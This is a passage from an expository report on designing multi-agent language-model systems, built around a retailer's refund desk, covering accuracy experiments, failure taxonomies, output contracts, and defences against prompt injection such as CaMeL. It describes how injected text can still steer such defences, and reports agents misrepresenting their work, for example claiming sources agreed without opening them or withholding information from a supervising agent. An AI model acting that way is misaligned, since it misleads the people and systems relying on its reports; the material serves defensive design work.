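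Every new boundary also requires someone to list everything the next model will need. In the experiment, the specification for the final decision at first left out the items on the invoice, which the worker needed to calculate the tax. Some designs could still calculate it because an earlier worker happened to repeat the missing information in its record. The two-worker design couldn't, and it always failed on invoices that needed an amount. A single model that sees the whole invoice can't have this problem. Santos corrected the specification and repeated the main experiment.

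### Extra tokens, timeouts and false records

The two-worker design used 23% more tokens than the single agent, so its better score might have come from the extra tokens. To test this, Santos gave the single agent a longer role description, three worked examples and room to write out intermediate steps. The single agent then used 11% more tokens, which brought it within 10% of the two-worker design, but its accuracy rose only from 75.5% to 76.5%. A second set of runs with the same prompt scored 76.0%.

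The two workers still led the single agent by 6.5 points, but the confidence interval ran from a 2.5-point lead for the single agent to a 16.5-point lead for the two workers. Under the rule he had set in advance, Santos had to report that prompt budget could explain the advantage. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, at least for the kinds of prompt he tried, because the extra tokens helped so little.

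He then deliberately caused failures. In one set of runs, he made the worker responsible for a randomly chosen decision time out. In another, he replaced one decision's record with a false one that had the right format and cited a plausible but wrong rule.

| Design | Normal accuracy | After a timeout | After a false record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75.5% | 73.5% | 56.0% |
| One worker | 72.0% | 88.0% | 40.5% |
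| Two workers | 83.0% | 81.0% | 34.5% |
| Three workers | 83.0% | 83.5% | 34.5% |
| Five workers | 77.0% | 77.5% | 31.0% |

Neither timeouts nor a brief failure of the tax-rate lookup tool clearly harmed any design. The one-worker design did much better after a timeout than in normal use. It used nearly three times as many tokens, equivalent to about two more attempts at the whole invoice, and the automatic checks filtered the results. Santos had predicted only that every design would cope with the timeout, so the improvement was unexpected and needs confirmation. If it is confirmed, repeated attempts by one broad model may improve accuracy more than dividing the work does, although they use over twice as many tokens as the three-worker design.

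The false records did serious damage because the checks covered format, citations and consistency, and most of the false records passed or led to further mistakes. The orchestrated designs eventually replaced the false record in about 78% of cases. They still got most invoices wrong because sometimes the replacement was also wrong or later workers had already used the false information.

The single agent's 56% overstates its advantage. Santos altered the single agent's answer only after it had made all five decisions, so the false record didn't affect its other decisions. In the orchestrated designs, later workers read the false record and relied on it. It is fairer to compare the orchestrated designs with each other. The design with one worker lost 31.5 points and those with more workers lost between 46 and 48.5, which suggests that extra boundaries made the damage worse, though the confidence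 intervals overlap considerably.

The experiment has one author, one model and 40 artificial invoices, and the same program generated both the invoices and the correct answers. Real invoices contain ambiguous descriptions and outdated registrations. A stronger model might get nearly all these cases right in any design. Santos calls the experiment a pilot and estimates that confirming effects of this size would take about 90 invoices. The experiment is still unusually useful because little else changed between the designs.

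### Tasks that divide well and tasks that don't

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested many more tasks but controlled the scope of each agent less closely. Their revised version of 2026 covers 260 combinations of model, task and design. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest dated from 2025. Besides a single agent, the researchers tested four designs:

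- Independent agents worked separately, and the system joined their outputs without comparing them.
- In the centralised design, an orchestrator directed the agents and combined their work.
- In the decentralised design, the agents debated with one another.
- The hybrid design had an orchestrator and also let agents exchange messages directly.

The table shows the single agent's average success rate on each set of tasks, and how much the best and worst multi-agent designs changed that rate. The changes are relative, so a rise from 35% to 63% counts as an increase of about 80%.

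| Tasks | Single agent | Best multi-agent design | Worst multi-agent design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| Office work (Workbench) | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
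| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

Across all tasks and designs, extra agents changed performance by an average of −0.3%, but this average is a poor guide to any particular task. To understand the extremes, Kim and colleagues examined records of what the agents did. On a financial question, one agent could look at news and regulation, another at company filings and a third at the effect on operations, while a single agent had to take these in turn and could not cover them all in depth. In PlanCraft, a single agent could craft a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the item. The centralised design assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft. The first two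 jobs were barely needed, and the agents spent effort reporting on them.

These results fit the distinction between reading and writing reasonably well, since financial research gained the most and software repair gained nothing. But web research, which is probably the closest of the six to Anthropic's test, gained only 9%. Kim and colleagues tried to give every design the same amount of computation, so this is some evidence that much of Anthropic's 90% gain came from using more computation. The comparison is loose because the tasks, models and agents all differed.

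It is also unclear how equal the budgets were. Kim and colleagues report matching the number of reasoning tokens, yet the single agent took 7 turns on average and the other designs took between 11 and 44. The agents also shared the same tools and differed mainly in their role prompts, so the experiment tests the effect of dividing the work more than the effect of restricting the models. On software repair and command-line work, each combination covered only 20 tasks, so a typical success rate was uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

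### When one agent already does well

Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents bring diminishing returns, and then losses, once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. If so, extra agents would help with fewer tasks as models improve. The average results fit the claim only roughly. Every multi-agent design did worse than the single agent on PlanCraft and SWE-bench Verified, where the single agent scored above 45%, but the decentralised design did slightly better than the single agent on Workbench, where the single agent scored highest.

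The statistical evidence is also weaker than the conclusion implies. The researchers fitted a regression in which the relevant term is the interaction between the single agent's success rate and the number of agents. This term is negative, as the claim requires, and significant at $p = 0.004$ if all 260 combinations count as independent observations. But they come from only six sets of tasks, and when the researchers allowed for this, the p-value rose to $0.105$. The term that stayed significant shows that all designs tend to do well where a single agent does well, which is not evidence of diminishing returns.

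A small test with newer models gives some support to the claim. On web research, GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and improved by a relative 6.7% with its best multi-agent design. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash scored 36% and 34% alone and improved by about 40%, also in relative terms. All three reached between 48% and 50%, so the models that started lower gained more.

The regression picked the best design for 87% of the held-out combinations from the main experiment. But it picked the hybrid design for all three newer models, and that design wasn't the best for any of them. This makes the regression an unreliable way to choose a design for a new model.

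More agents also mean more coordination. Kim and colleagues fitted the average number of turns $T$ to the number of agents $n$ as

$$T = 2.72\,(n + 0.5)^{1.724}.$$

The paper estimates that three agents need about 24 turns and six need about 69. It concludes that beyond three or four agents, each one has too little budget left for its own reasoning. But in tests with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, so the limit depends on the model and the task.

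Kim and colleagues report an "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for the centralised design. These figures are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the tokens in the agents' execution records. The first figure can't mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers as a single agent, because the single agent already failed on 53% of tasks.

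The ratio of failures is

$$A = \frac{1 - P_{\text{multi}}}{1 - P_{\text{single}}},$$

where each $P$ is a success rate. The average success rates were 46.6% for the single agent, 37.0% for independent agents, 46.3% for the centralised design, 47.7% for the decentralised and 45.2% for the hybrid. These give ratios of 1.18, 1.01, 0.98 and 1.03 for the four multi-agent designs, slightly lower than the range of about 1.1 to 1.3 that Kim and colleagues state. Independent agents failed about 18% more often than a single agent, and the other three designs failed about equally often. That still supports having something that compares the agents' work before combining it, but the benefit is far smaller than 17.2 and 4.4 would suggest.

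### One agent with several sets of instructions

If the component models share a base model and differ mostly in their prompts, a developer could give all the prompts to one agent and let it use each in turn. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (Xu et al., 2026) argues for this and presents a system called OneFlow. According to Santos's summary of the argument, the agents in many systems differ only in their prompts, tools and place in the workflow, and a strong single agent can match such systems at lower cost.

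Xiaoxiao Li (2026) studied a similar replacement in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*. A *skill* here is a set of instructions for one kind of job, which the agent selects when needed. According to Santos, Li found that the agent's ability to select the right skill breaks down fairly abruptly once the library of skills grows past a certain size. Arranging the skills in a hierarchy, so that the agent chooses a group and then a skill within it, can reduce the problem.

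Four skills are presumably well within any such capacity, so a single agent might run the refund desk as accurately as four models and more cheaply. But like the general model, it would have access to all the information and need every tool. Santos's definition of workers partly answers Xu and colleagues, because two workers count as different only if they differ in role, permitted tools, visible information or how they exchange results. A different prompt isn't enough. Still, his matched-token test didn't show that these differences improved accuracy. A retailer that wants several models mainly for accuracy should therefore compare them with a good single agent first.

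### Where to put a boundary

For accuracy, a boundary is worth adding if it prevents more wrong results than it causes, by enough to justify the extra tokens and delay. The VAT experiment and the comparison of agent designs suggest some guidance:

- Put a boundary where a short record can hold everything the next model needs.
- Keep decisions together if they depend closely on one another.
- Divide searches that can run at the same time, and let one model write the result.
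- Check the content of a record, as well as its format, wherever a false one would do serious damage.

The advice to keep closely dependent decisions together has the best support. On PlanCraft, every multi-agent design did much worse than a single agent on average across nine models, and the five-worker VAT design did badly when it had to combine separate conclusions. Finance Agent and Anthropic's test give good support for dividing parallel searches, but BrowseComp-Plus gives much less. The advice about short records rests mainly on the VAT experiment, where the most useful boundary came after two decisions that the system could record in a few fields. Santos proposes a similar rule for his own task, with a single boundary between preparing the facts and deciding the tax treatment, but he doesn't recommend it for other tasks. The false records in his experiment show why content checks are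 necessary, but he didn't test any check designed to catch them.

For the refund desk, this guidance suggests three models instead of four. The intake model can stay separate if its record has room for unusual offers, such as a customer offering to accept half the price, and if code compares the item with the original order. One model should probably decide both eligibility and the amount, because the reason for a refund often determines how much the customer should get. If only the lid is damaged, for example, the retailer might offer the price of a new lid. The reply model would remain the only one that writes to the customer. The retailer might still want to keep eligibility and payment separate for security, even if this reduces accuracy somewhat.

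To find out whether merging those two models helps, the retailer can run both designs on the same past cases and count only the cases where one is right and the other is wrong. Suppose the merged design corrects $F$ cases and spoils $B$. If the designs were equally good, the difference $F - B$ would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{F+B}$, so a convincing improvement needs

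$$F - B > 2\sqrt{F+B}.$$

If the merged design changes the results of 30 of 200 test cases, it has to correct at least 21 and spoil at most 9 before luck becomes an unlikely explanation for the improvement. Correcting 18 and spoiling 12 would raise accuracy in the test by three percentage points, but that gain could easily be luck.

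## How errors pass between models

At each boundary on the refund desk, one component's output becomes another's input. The receiving model usually gets the answer without the reasoning behind it, so a wrong answer in the right format looks the same as a correct one.

### Information lost at a boundary

When the intake model reduces a customer's message to four fields, it discards most of what she wrote and any record of its own uncertainty. Two readings of a sentence may have been plausible, but the field holds only the one the model selected. The policy model then uses that field as a fact about the purchase, although it is a guess about what the customer meant.

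Later components can't undo this loss by working more carefully. Let $X$ be the customer's message, $M$ the intake model's record of it and $D$ the policy model's decision. If $D$ depends on $X$ only through $M$, then for any given order record

$$I(X;D) \le I(X;M),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. This is a standard result of information theory called the data processing inequality. To get back something the record left out, a component has to look at the message again or ask the customer.

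A fixed format can lose the same kind of information every time. For example, Mason found data loss in Gemini CLI, where a rigid summary format could drop the user's saved preferences.

Confidence can also grow as output passes from one model to the next. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which several models worked in sequence to estimate a probability. The later stages never checked whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence, and the system produced a confident estimate.

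### One misread request

Suppose a customer writes, "I ordered two kettles, and one has a cracked lid. I'd like a refund for it." The kettles cost $40 each. The intake model gets the order number and the remedy right, but it records the item as "two kettles" and the reason as "arrived with cracked lids".

| Component | Check at this point | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intake model | Code confirms that the four fields are present and in the right format | Passes |
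| Policy model | The model compares the request with the order and the return period | Passes, because she did buy two kettles recently |
| Payment model | None on the number of damaged items | Proposes $80 |
| Payment code | The amount is no more than she paid, and the order has no earlier refund | Passes, because she paid exactly $80 |
| Reply model | None | Apologises for two damaged kettles |

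The retailer lost $40 even though every check worked as designed, because the checks can catch a misreading only if it conflicts with another record. If the customer had bought one kettle, the policy model could have detected that the order didn't contain two. If she had already received a refund, the payment code would have stopped the payment. Here the misreading conflicts only with her original message, which no component after the intake model receives.

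A staff member reviewing the case later would find a request, an approval, a payment and a letter that all agree. All four depend on the intake model's reading of one sentence, so their agreement doesn't confirm that reading. *MAESTRO* (2026), which presents a set of tests for multi-agent systems, likewise reports that faulty runs often finish without a hard error signal.

The customer knows about the mistake, but she may not write back to return $40. She would be much more likely to complain if both kettles were damaged and the desk refunded only one. A retailer that learns about misreadings only from complaints will therefore undercount them, especially those in the customer's favour.

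### Fourteen ways for a multi-agent system to fail

The most influential evidence from real systems comes from Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They ran seven open-source systems on the kinds of task each was built for and kept more than 200 complete records, or *traces*, of what the agents wrote and did. The traces averaged over 15,000 lines each.

They didn't begin with a list of failures. Annotators first read more than 150 traces from five of the systems, labelled whatever went wrong, and gradually grouped the labels into types. Three annotators then tested the list by labelling the same five traces independently. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

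$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of judgments on which two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Agreement in the first round was only 0.24. The annotators then rewrote their definitions and reached 0.92 on five new traces, then 0.84 on another five. The paper's main figure of 0.88 is the average of these last two rounds, so it seems to rest on ten traces. Agreement was 0.79 on two other systems that were not used to develop the list.

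OpenAI's o1, a language model, labelled the traces that people had not labelled. With examples in its prompt, it agreed with the third-round human labels on 94% of judgments, for a kappa of 0.77. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 74% agreement. The model missed 23% of the failures that people had found, so the shares below are approximate.

| Category | Failure | Share of recorded failures |
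|---|---|---|
| Specification | Repeats a step it has already done | 17.1% |
| | Departs from the task's instructions | 11.0% |
| | Doesn't recognise when to stop | 9.8% |
| | Loses part of the conversation history | 3.3% |
| | Departs from its assigned role | 0.5% |
| Coordination between agents | Acts differently from its own reasoning | 14.0% |
| | Proceeds on a guess instead of asking | 11.7% |
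| | Drifts away from the task | 7.2% |
| | Restarts the conversation | 2.3% |
| | Withholds information another agent needs | 1.7% |
| | Ignores another agent's input | 0.2% |
| Verification | Stops too early | 7.8% |
| | Checks nothing, or not enough | 6.8% |
| | Checks incorrectly | 6.7% |

In one trace, a phone agent withheld information from its supervising agent. The supervisor told it to log in with an email address and a password. The phone agent had just read instructions stating that the username was a phone number, but it tried the email address anyway. When the login failed, it told the supervisor that the credentials were wrong and asked for the correct ones, without mentioning that the username had to be a phone number. The supervisor didn't ask what kind of username the service needed, and the task failed after repeated attempts.

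Losses like this one, including lost history, restarted conversations, withheld information and ignored input, make up about 7.5% of the failures in the table, or 19% if every failure to ask for clarification counts too. The most common failures, such as repeating a step, could just as easily happen to a single agent. Cemri and colleagues didn't label single-agent runs for comparison, so the table can't show how many failures came from dividing the work. The traces can also contain several failures each, so a common failure isn't necessarily the one that ruined the result.

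AG2 failed on 41% of competition mathematics problems, Magentic-One on 62% of questions for a general assistant, HyperAgent on 74.7% of software repairs, and AppWorld on 86.7% of tasks involving services such as Gmail and Spotify. MetaGPT and ChatDev, which both imitate a software company, failed on 60% and 66.7% of a set of small programs. Only these last two rates come from the same tasks. The systems ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3 models, so the rates don't describe how current models would perform.

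### Attempts to fix ChatDev

ChatDev's review agents approved a chess game that accepted illegal moves. They checked things like whether the code compiled and had comments, but didn't compare the game with the rules of chess. A clearer request didn't always help. When asked for a Wordle game with a new word each day, ChatDev used a short fixed list of words, and it did so again when the prompt explicitly prohibited one.

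Cemri and colleagues tried two changes while keeping the base model and the requests the same. Better descriptions of the agents' roles raised the success rate by 9.4 percentage points, and an extra review that checked the program against the task's purpose raised it by 15.6 points. With only 32 tasks, these gains amount to three and five more working programs. By the rough rule at the end of the previous section, a gain of five is convincing only if the change broke no program that had worked before, and a gain of three isn't convincing even then.

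Changes to AG2 also helped, but only slightly on tasks it already did well. The researchers conclude that many failures come from how a system is organised and that better models alone won't remove them. The ChatDev results show that a change in organisation can help even when the model stays the same, but they can't show how many failures a better model would have avoided in the same organisation.

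### Failures with newer models

Later research has mostly applied or extended this list of failures, and hasn't repeated the original measurements on the same systems with newer models, so it is unknown whether the shares would be similar with 2026 models. The collection has grown to 1,642 traces, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026).

The largest of the newer studies used much stronger models. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) examined more than 2,500 runs with agents based on Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6, Grok 4.6 and related models. Each agent worked in its own isolated environment for a different person or organisation and could communicate with the others only by message. The 488 scenarios included legal work, customer records and contract negotiations.

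They found no case in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. In one run, the lead agent accepted text that another agent had quoted from websites and reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the sites. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but otherwise claims were properly checked only when the system enforced it, for instance with code that compared two sets of numbers and rejected the result if they differed.

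Some agents also reported that information was missing when they had not asked for it. In an antitrust case, the lead agent wrote that an expert's report had not been provided, although another agent on its list of contacts had it. Agents mostly contacted another agent only if the task stated that the other agent held a missing document. Correct information could also be lost at the last step. In a security scenario, an agent named the right computer in its written explanation but entered a different one in the field that counted as its answer.

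These agents served different and sometimes competing interests, so unlike the refund desk's components, they had reasons to conceal things. But competing interests probably don't explain the agents' general failure to check sources, since many of the scenarios were fully cooperative. The researchers relied heavily on automated labelling and claim only that the failures occur, not how often.

Incorrect checks are also more common in failed runs than in successful ones. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports them in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful runs with Gemini 3 Flash. The figures were 83% and 43% with Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. Part of this gap exists by definition, because a system that accepts a wrong final answer has checked it incorrectly.

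The 2025 list is incomplete. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) sorts failures into 65 types, and 63% of the failures it collected from GitHub projects belong to types with no counterpart among the original 14. Many of these presumably arise while developers connect or maintain a system, so a transcript of agents at work wouldn't show them. The frequencies can also change with the design. Ignored input was the rarest failure on the 2025 list, but in *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) it became common on software repairs when something outside the agent decided when the agent consulted a stronger model.

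People also find it harder to agree on the cause of a failure than on whether one occurred. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators chose the main type of failure from four categories, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.62. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), initial agreement on a similar scale was 0.72 for which agent was responsible and 0.64 for the step where the failure began. Agreement is harder because a failure can have more than one plausible cause. In the example of the two kettles, the intake model misread the message, but a retailer could reasonably blame whoever designed a record with no separate field for the number of damaged items.

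### Writing a contract for a model's output

A contract at a boundary has to specify more than a format, because a model can fill in every field and still be wrong. The retailer could require the intake model to return a record like this:

```
{
  "order_number": "48213",
  "product": "kettle",
  "number_damaged": 1,
  "evidence": "one has a cracked lid",
  "remedy": "refund",
  "date_of_damage": "unknown: customer did not say"
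}
```

A full contract has six parts, and each catches different faults.

| Part | Example | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed fields | The number damaged is a whole number; amounts are in dollars and include tax | Missing fields, words in place of numbers | A wrong number |
| Allowed values | The number damaged can't exceed the number ordered | Impossible quantities, invented remedies | The wrong choice among permitted values |
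| Evidence for each claim | The customer's exact words | Claims with no basis in the message | A genuine quotation that the model misunderstood |
| A way to answer "unknown" | "Customer did not say" | Guesses made only to fill a field | Confident mistakes |
| Conditions for relying on the output | An approval lasts one day and lapses if the order changes | Outdated approvals | Mistakes made within the conditions |
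| A separate check | A second reading of the message, made without seeing the first | Misreadings by the first model | Mistakes that both readings share |

The first two parts wouldn't have caught the misread request, because two is a whole number and the customer did order two kettles. Quoted evidence would have helped more. Code can confirm that the words "one has a cracked lid" appear in the message, and a reviewer who sees them beside the number 2 can spot the contradiction. The retailer should probably keep the quotation for the reviewer and not pass it to the policy model, because the customer's words could include malicious instructions.

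A component that returns "unknown" should include the reason. The customer may not have mentioned something, she may have mentioned it unclearly, or the component may never have looked for it. The antitrust agent's report treated information the agent had never looked for as information that wasn't there. The orchestrator should ask the customer in the first two cases and run the missing search in the third. If the contract doesn't allow "unknown" as a value, a model that must fill in every field can only guess.

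The conditions for relying on an output can include a level of confidence. Cemri and colleagues suggest something similar, with agents that act only when their confidence exceeds a threshold. Suppose a field is correct with probability $p$, a mistake costs the retailer $L$, and it costs $c$ for a member of staff to settle the question. Referring the case is cheaper when

$$(1-p)L > c.$$

If a mistake costs $40 and a review costs $4, the retailer should refer any case with more than a 10% chance of error. But a model's stated confidence may not match its accuracy. To test this, the retailer can take the fields the model marked as 90% certain and count how many were right.

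How well the separate check works depends heavily on what the checker sees. A reviewer that receives the finished record and the question "Is this correct?" starts from the answer it is supposed to test. It is better to give a second model only the original message, ask how many items were damaged, and have code compare the two answers. If one model answered 2 kettles and the other answered 1, the case would go to a person. Two models can still misread the message in the same way, so the most independent check may be to ask the customer, "You would like a refund for two damaged kettles. Is that right?" This would catch most misreadings, but not a false claim by a customer who wants the extra money.

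The contract should also state which field takes precedence if two conflict. On the refund desk, code can check the amount in the reply model's letter against the completed payment before the letter goes out. The security agent's output had this kind of mismatch when its explanation gave the right answer but the answer it filed was wrong.

Nobody seems to have tested all six parts together. The case for evidence and separate checks is mostly indirect. It comes from Santos's false tax records, which usually passed format and consistency checks, and from agents that never went back to a source unless code forced a comparison. Each part also takes resources to build and run, so it makes sense to start with the fields that determine payments.

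The whole desk would still need testing even if every boundary had a good contract. *The Ineliminable Anchor* points out that accidents can arise from interactions when every component works as designed. For example, the desk might correctly refund a cracked kettle while the warehouse correctly sends a replacement under its own rules. The customer would end up with both, even though each record satisfied its contract.

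### What MCP and Agent2Agent specify

Two public protocols standardise some of what passes between components. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, connects AI applications to tools and data. *Survey of LLM Agent Communication with MCP* (Sarkar and Sarkar, 2025) explains that, before MCP, every application needed its own connection to every tool. Ten applications and twenty tools could therefore require 200 connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and each tool needs only one implementation, for a total of 30.

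*MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) explains that an MCP server can offer tools, *resources* (data the model can read) and *prompts* (reusable templates). Each tool has a name, a plain-language description and an input schema. The protocol's June 2025 revision also lets a tool declare an output schema, and the November 2025 revision added experimental support for long-running tasks.

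Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google created and the Linux Foundation took over in 2025, covers requests between agents, including agents that belong to different companies. An agent publishes a card that describes its skills and how to reach it. Another agent can then send it a task, which passes through defined states such as working, completed and failed. One state indicates that the agent needs more input, which gives it a standard way to request information instead of guessing, although the model still has to identify when it needs more input.

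Both protocols make it easier to enforce the first two parts of a contract, since a schema can require a whole number and list the allowed remedies. The developer has to handle almost all of the rest. A schema can't establish whether one kettle was damaged or two, and "completed" means only that an agent has finished, so its answer may still be wrong. Much of the meaning is in the written descriptions, which a model has to interpret. Rodrigues and Vas warn against a tool with a single function, named something like "do anything", that accepts any action and any values. MCP permits such a tool, but the model can learn almost nothing from its schema about what the tool does.

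Shekkizhar and colleagues found that replacing A2A connections with direct relays did not systematically change the results. Outcomes varied with message length and the number of agents. They recommend adding standard fields for an agent's capabilities, the source of each claim and what the receiver may disclose, but they didn't test whether these fields would help.

The refund desk doesn't need either protocol as long as its components run inside one program, although MCP could be a convenient way to connect the order database. A2A might become useful if the courier had an agent that reported damaged parcels. The two companies would still have to agree whether "damaged" refers to the box or the kettle inside.

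## Limiting damage by limiting permissions

Even with a good contract at every boundary, some wrong records will get through, and permissions determine how much harm they can do. The reply model on the refund desk can't issue a refund, even if it makes a mistake or a customer deliberately misleads it, because it has no access to the payment service. This argument for restriction doesn't depend on narrow models being more accurate, so the mixed results on dividing work don't weaken it.

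### Least privilege and the confused deputy

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) recommends giving every program and user only the permissions their job requires, a rule known as *least privilege*. *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends this rule to capabilities, and recommends sending each request to a model with the minimum capabilities the request needs. Choosing less capable models could backfire, because most of the small models in Lei and colleagues' tests were easier to lead off topic than the best large ones.

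Least privilege doesn't help when a program needs a permission and then uses it on behalf of someone who lacks it. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norman Hardy described a compiler that kept usage statistics in a protected directory and so had permission to write there. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it even though the user had no permission to change it. Hardy called such a program a *confused deputy*.

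The payment code on the refund desk would be a confused deputy if it paid whatever the payment model proposed, because a customer who influenced the proposal could then spend the retailer's money. The code can limit this risk by checking each proposal against the original payment.

### Prompt injection

Language models easily become confused deputies because their instructions and data arrive in the same stream of text. *Prompt injection* is an attack that places instructions in text the model will process, to make the model do something its developer or user didn't intend. The attacker may be the user, or a third party who wrote an email or web page that the model reads. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists separating instructions from data inside a model as an open research problem.

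Training has made many models more resistant to attack, but apparently none is immune. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) cites a test with 272,000 attacks in which all 13 leading models complied with some, at rates between 0.5% and 8.5%. A persistent attacker needs only one success, and at 0.5% per attempt, 500 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 92% of the time. The retailer therefore has to plan for an occasional success and limit the damage a successful attack can do.

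### Separating the model that reads from the model that plans

In 2023, Willison proposed dividing an agent into one model that plans and another that reads untrusted text. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), turns this into a full system. According to Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, it works roughly as follows:

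1. A planning model receives the user's request and a description of the tools, and writes a short program for the task. It hasn't seen any outside text, so no outside text can influence the program.
2. Ordinary code runs the program. When a step fetches an email or a document, the code stores the text in a variable that the planning model can't read.
3. If the text needs interpreting, the code passes it to a reading model that has no tools. The answer goes into another variable.
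4. The code records where every value came from.
5. Before each tool call, the code compares the origins of the values with a security policy.

Suppose a member of staff asks such a system to forward a customer's complaint to the returns department. The program might be:

```
order   = look_up_order(case)
message = read_message(case)
summary = reader("Summarise this complaint", message, order)
send_email("returns department", summary)
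```

If the message contains an instruction to send the order details to someone else, the reading model may well follow it, but it can't send anything. The worst it can do is write a misleading summary. The program has only one email step, and the planning model chose the recipient before any code opened the message.

Step 4 matters when the recipient's address itself comes from the message. Write $O(v)$ for the set of sources that a value $v$ depends on. If the code computes $v$ from $a$ and $b$, then

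$$O(v) = O(a) \cup O(b).$$

The summary above depends on both the message and the order record. A policy could forbid sending anything that depends on the order record to an address that depends on the message.

CaMeL guarantees that outside text can't add a step to the program, but the text can still influence which of the planned branches the program takes and change the values that the steps use. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, showed this in a simulated smart home. The homeowner asked a CaMeL system to give their daughter access to the front door, using an identity number from a recent message. The number was false, so the system followed the planned steps but gave the wrong person access. Policies on the origin of values are meant to prevent this, but someone has to write one that covers the case.

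Tracking origins can also miss a message's influence on a result, as *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out and Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a program sets the refund to $40 if the message mentions damage and to zero otherwise. Both numbers come from the trusted program, so the code may label the refund as trusted even though the message determined the amount.

### The tasks CaMeL loses

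The usual test for such defences is AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in office work, banking, messaging and travel, with attacks hidden in the data that the agent reads. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while the SecureClaw system completed 59. In *EvoSafeHarness* (2026), CaMeL again stopped every attack and completed 41.0% of the tasks, compared with 82.8% for that team's own system. These figures may understate how many tasks CaMeL can complete, because both teams were promoting rival defences and the SecureClaw team had to adapt CaMeL's software.

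Peters-Gill and colleagues, by contrast, describe the loss in earlier AgentDojo tests as comparatively modest. One of them, Ilia Shumailov, helped develop CaMeL. But they also measured a substantial loss in their own tests of five models on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about managing industrial equipment, where an orchestrator directs four specialised agents. Running CaMeL on every agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

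Most of the lost tasks failed because the planning model had to write the whole program before it received any data. If an order record turns out to refer to a second record, an ordinary agent can open that one too, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program allowed for it. The planning model also needs the format of each tool's results in advance, so the researchers had to add this to the tool descriptions.

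In several AssetOpsBench runs, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates, so it returned data for a similar machine or period. The orchestrator's program used this data because its planning model never saw the substitution. Although CaMeL stops attacks, it can therefore make accidental errors harder to notice.

The refund desk would lose much less, because nearly every case follows the same steps. A programmer has already written those steps into the orchestrator, so the desk has a fixed plan without needing a planning model.

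### Simpler designs

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) compares six designs, of which CaMeL is the most elaborate. All six follow the rule that once a model has read untrusted text, the system must make it impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
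|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Cause the wrong listed action, if it is in the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change the contents of a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate call reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Change the answer for its own document |
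| Dual model | A model without tools reads the text, and the planning model handles the results only as named variables | Change what a variable contains |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a complete program, as in CaMeL | Change the values that the program processes |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Influence the query that the model made from the message |

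One of their case studies resembles the refund desk. A furniture retailer's chatbot answers questions and can file returns or cancel orders. A classifier that rejects off-topic messages isn't enough to protect it, because one message can combine a relevant request with an irrelevant one, and the classifier must accept or reject the whole message. The researchers suggest a list of permitted requests and removing the customer's words before the model writes its answer. To stop one customer from returning another's order, the retailer should rely on the customer's login rather than the model's judgement.

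Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with the current kind of language model, but that agents built for one application can. They reason from ten case studies and report no measurements. Their argument for narrow systems is still strong, because a developer can list the permitted actions only if the system has a limited job.

### When one component asks another to act

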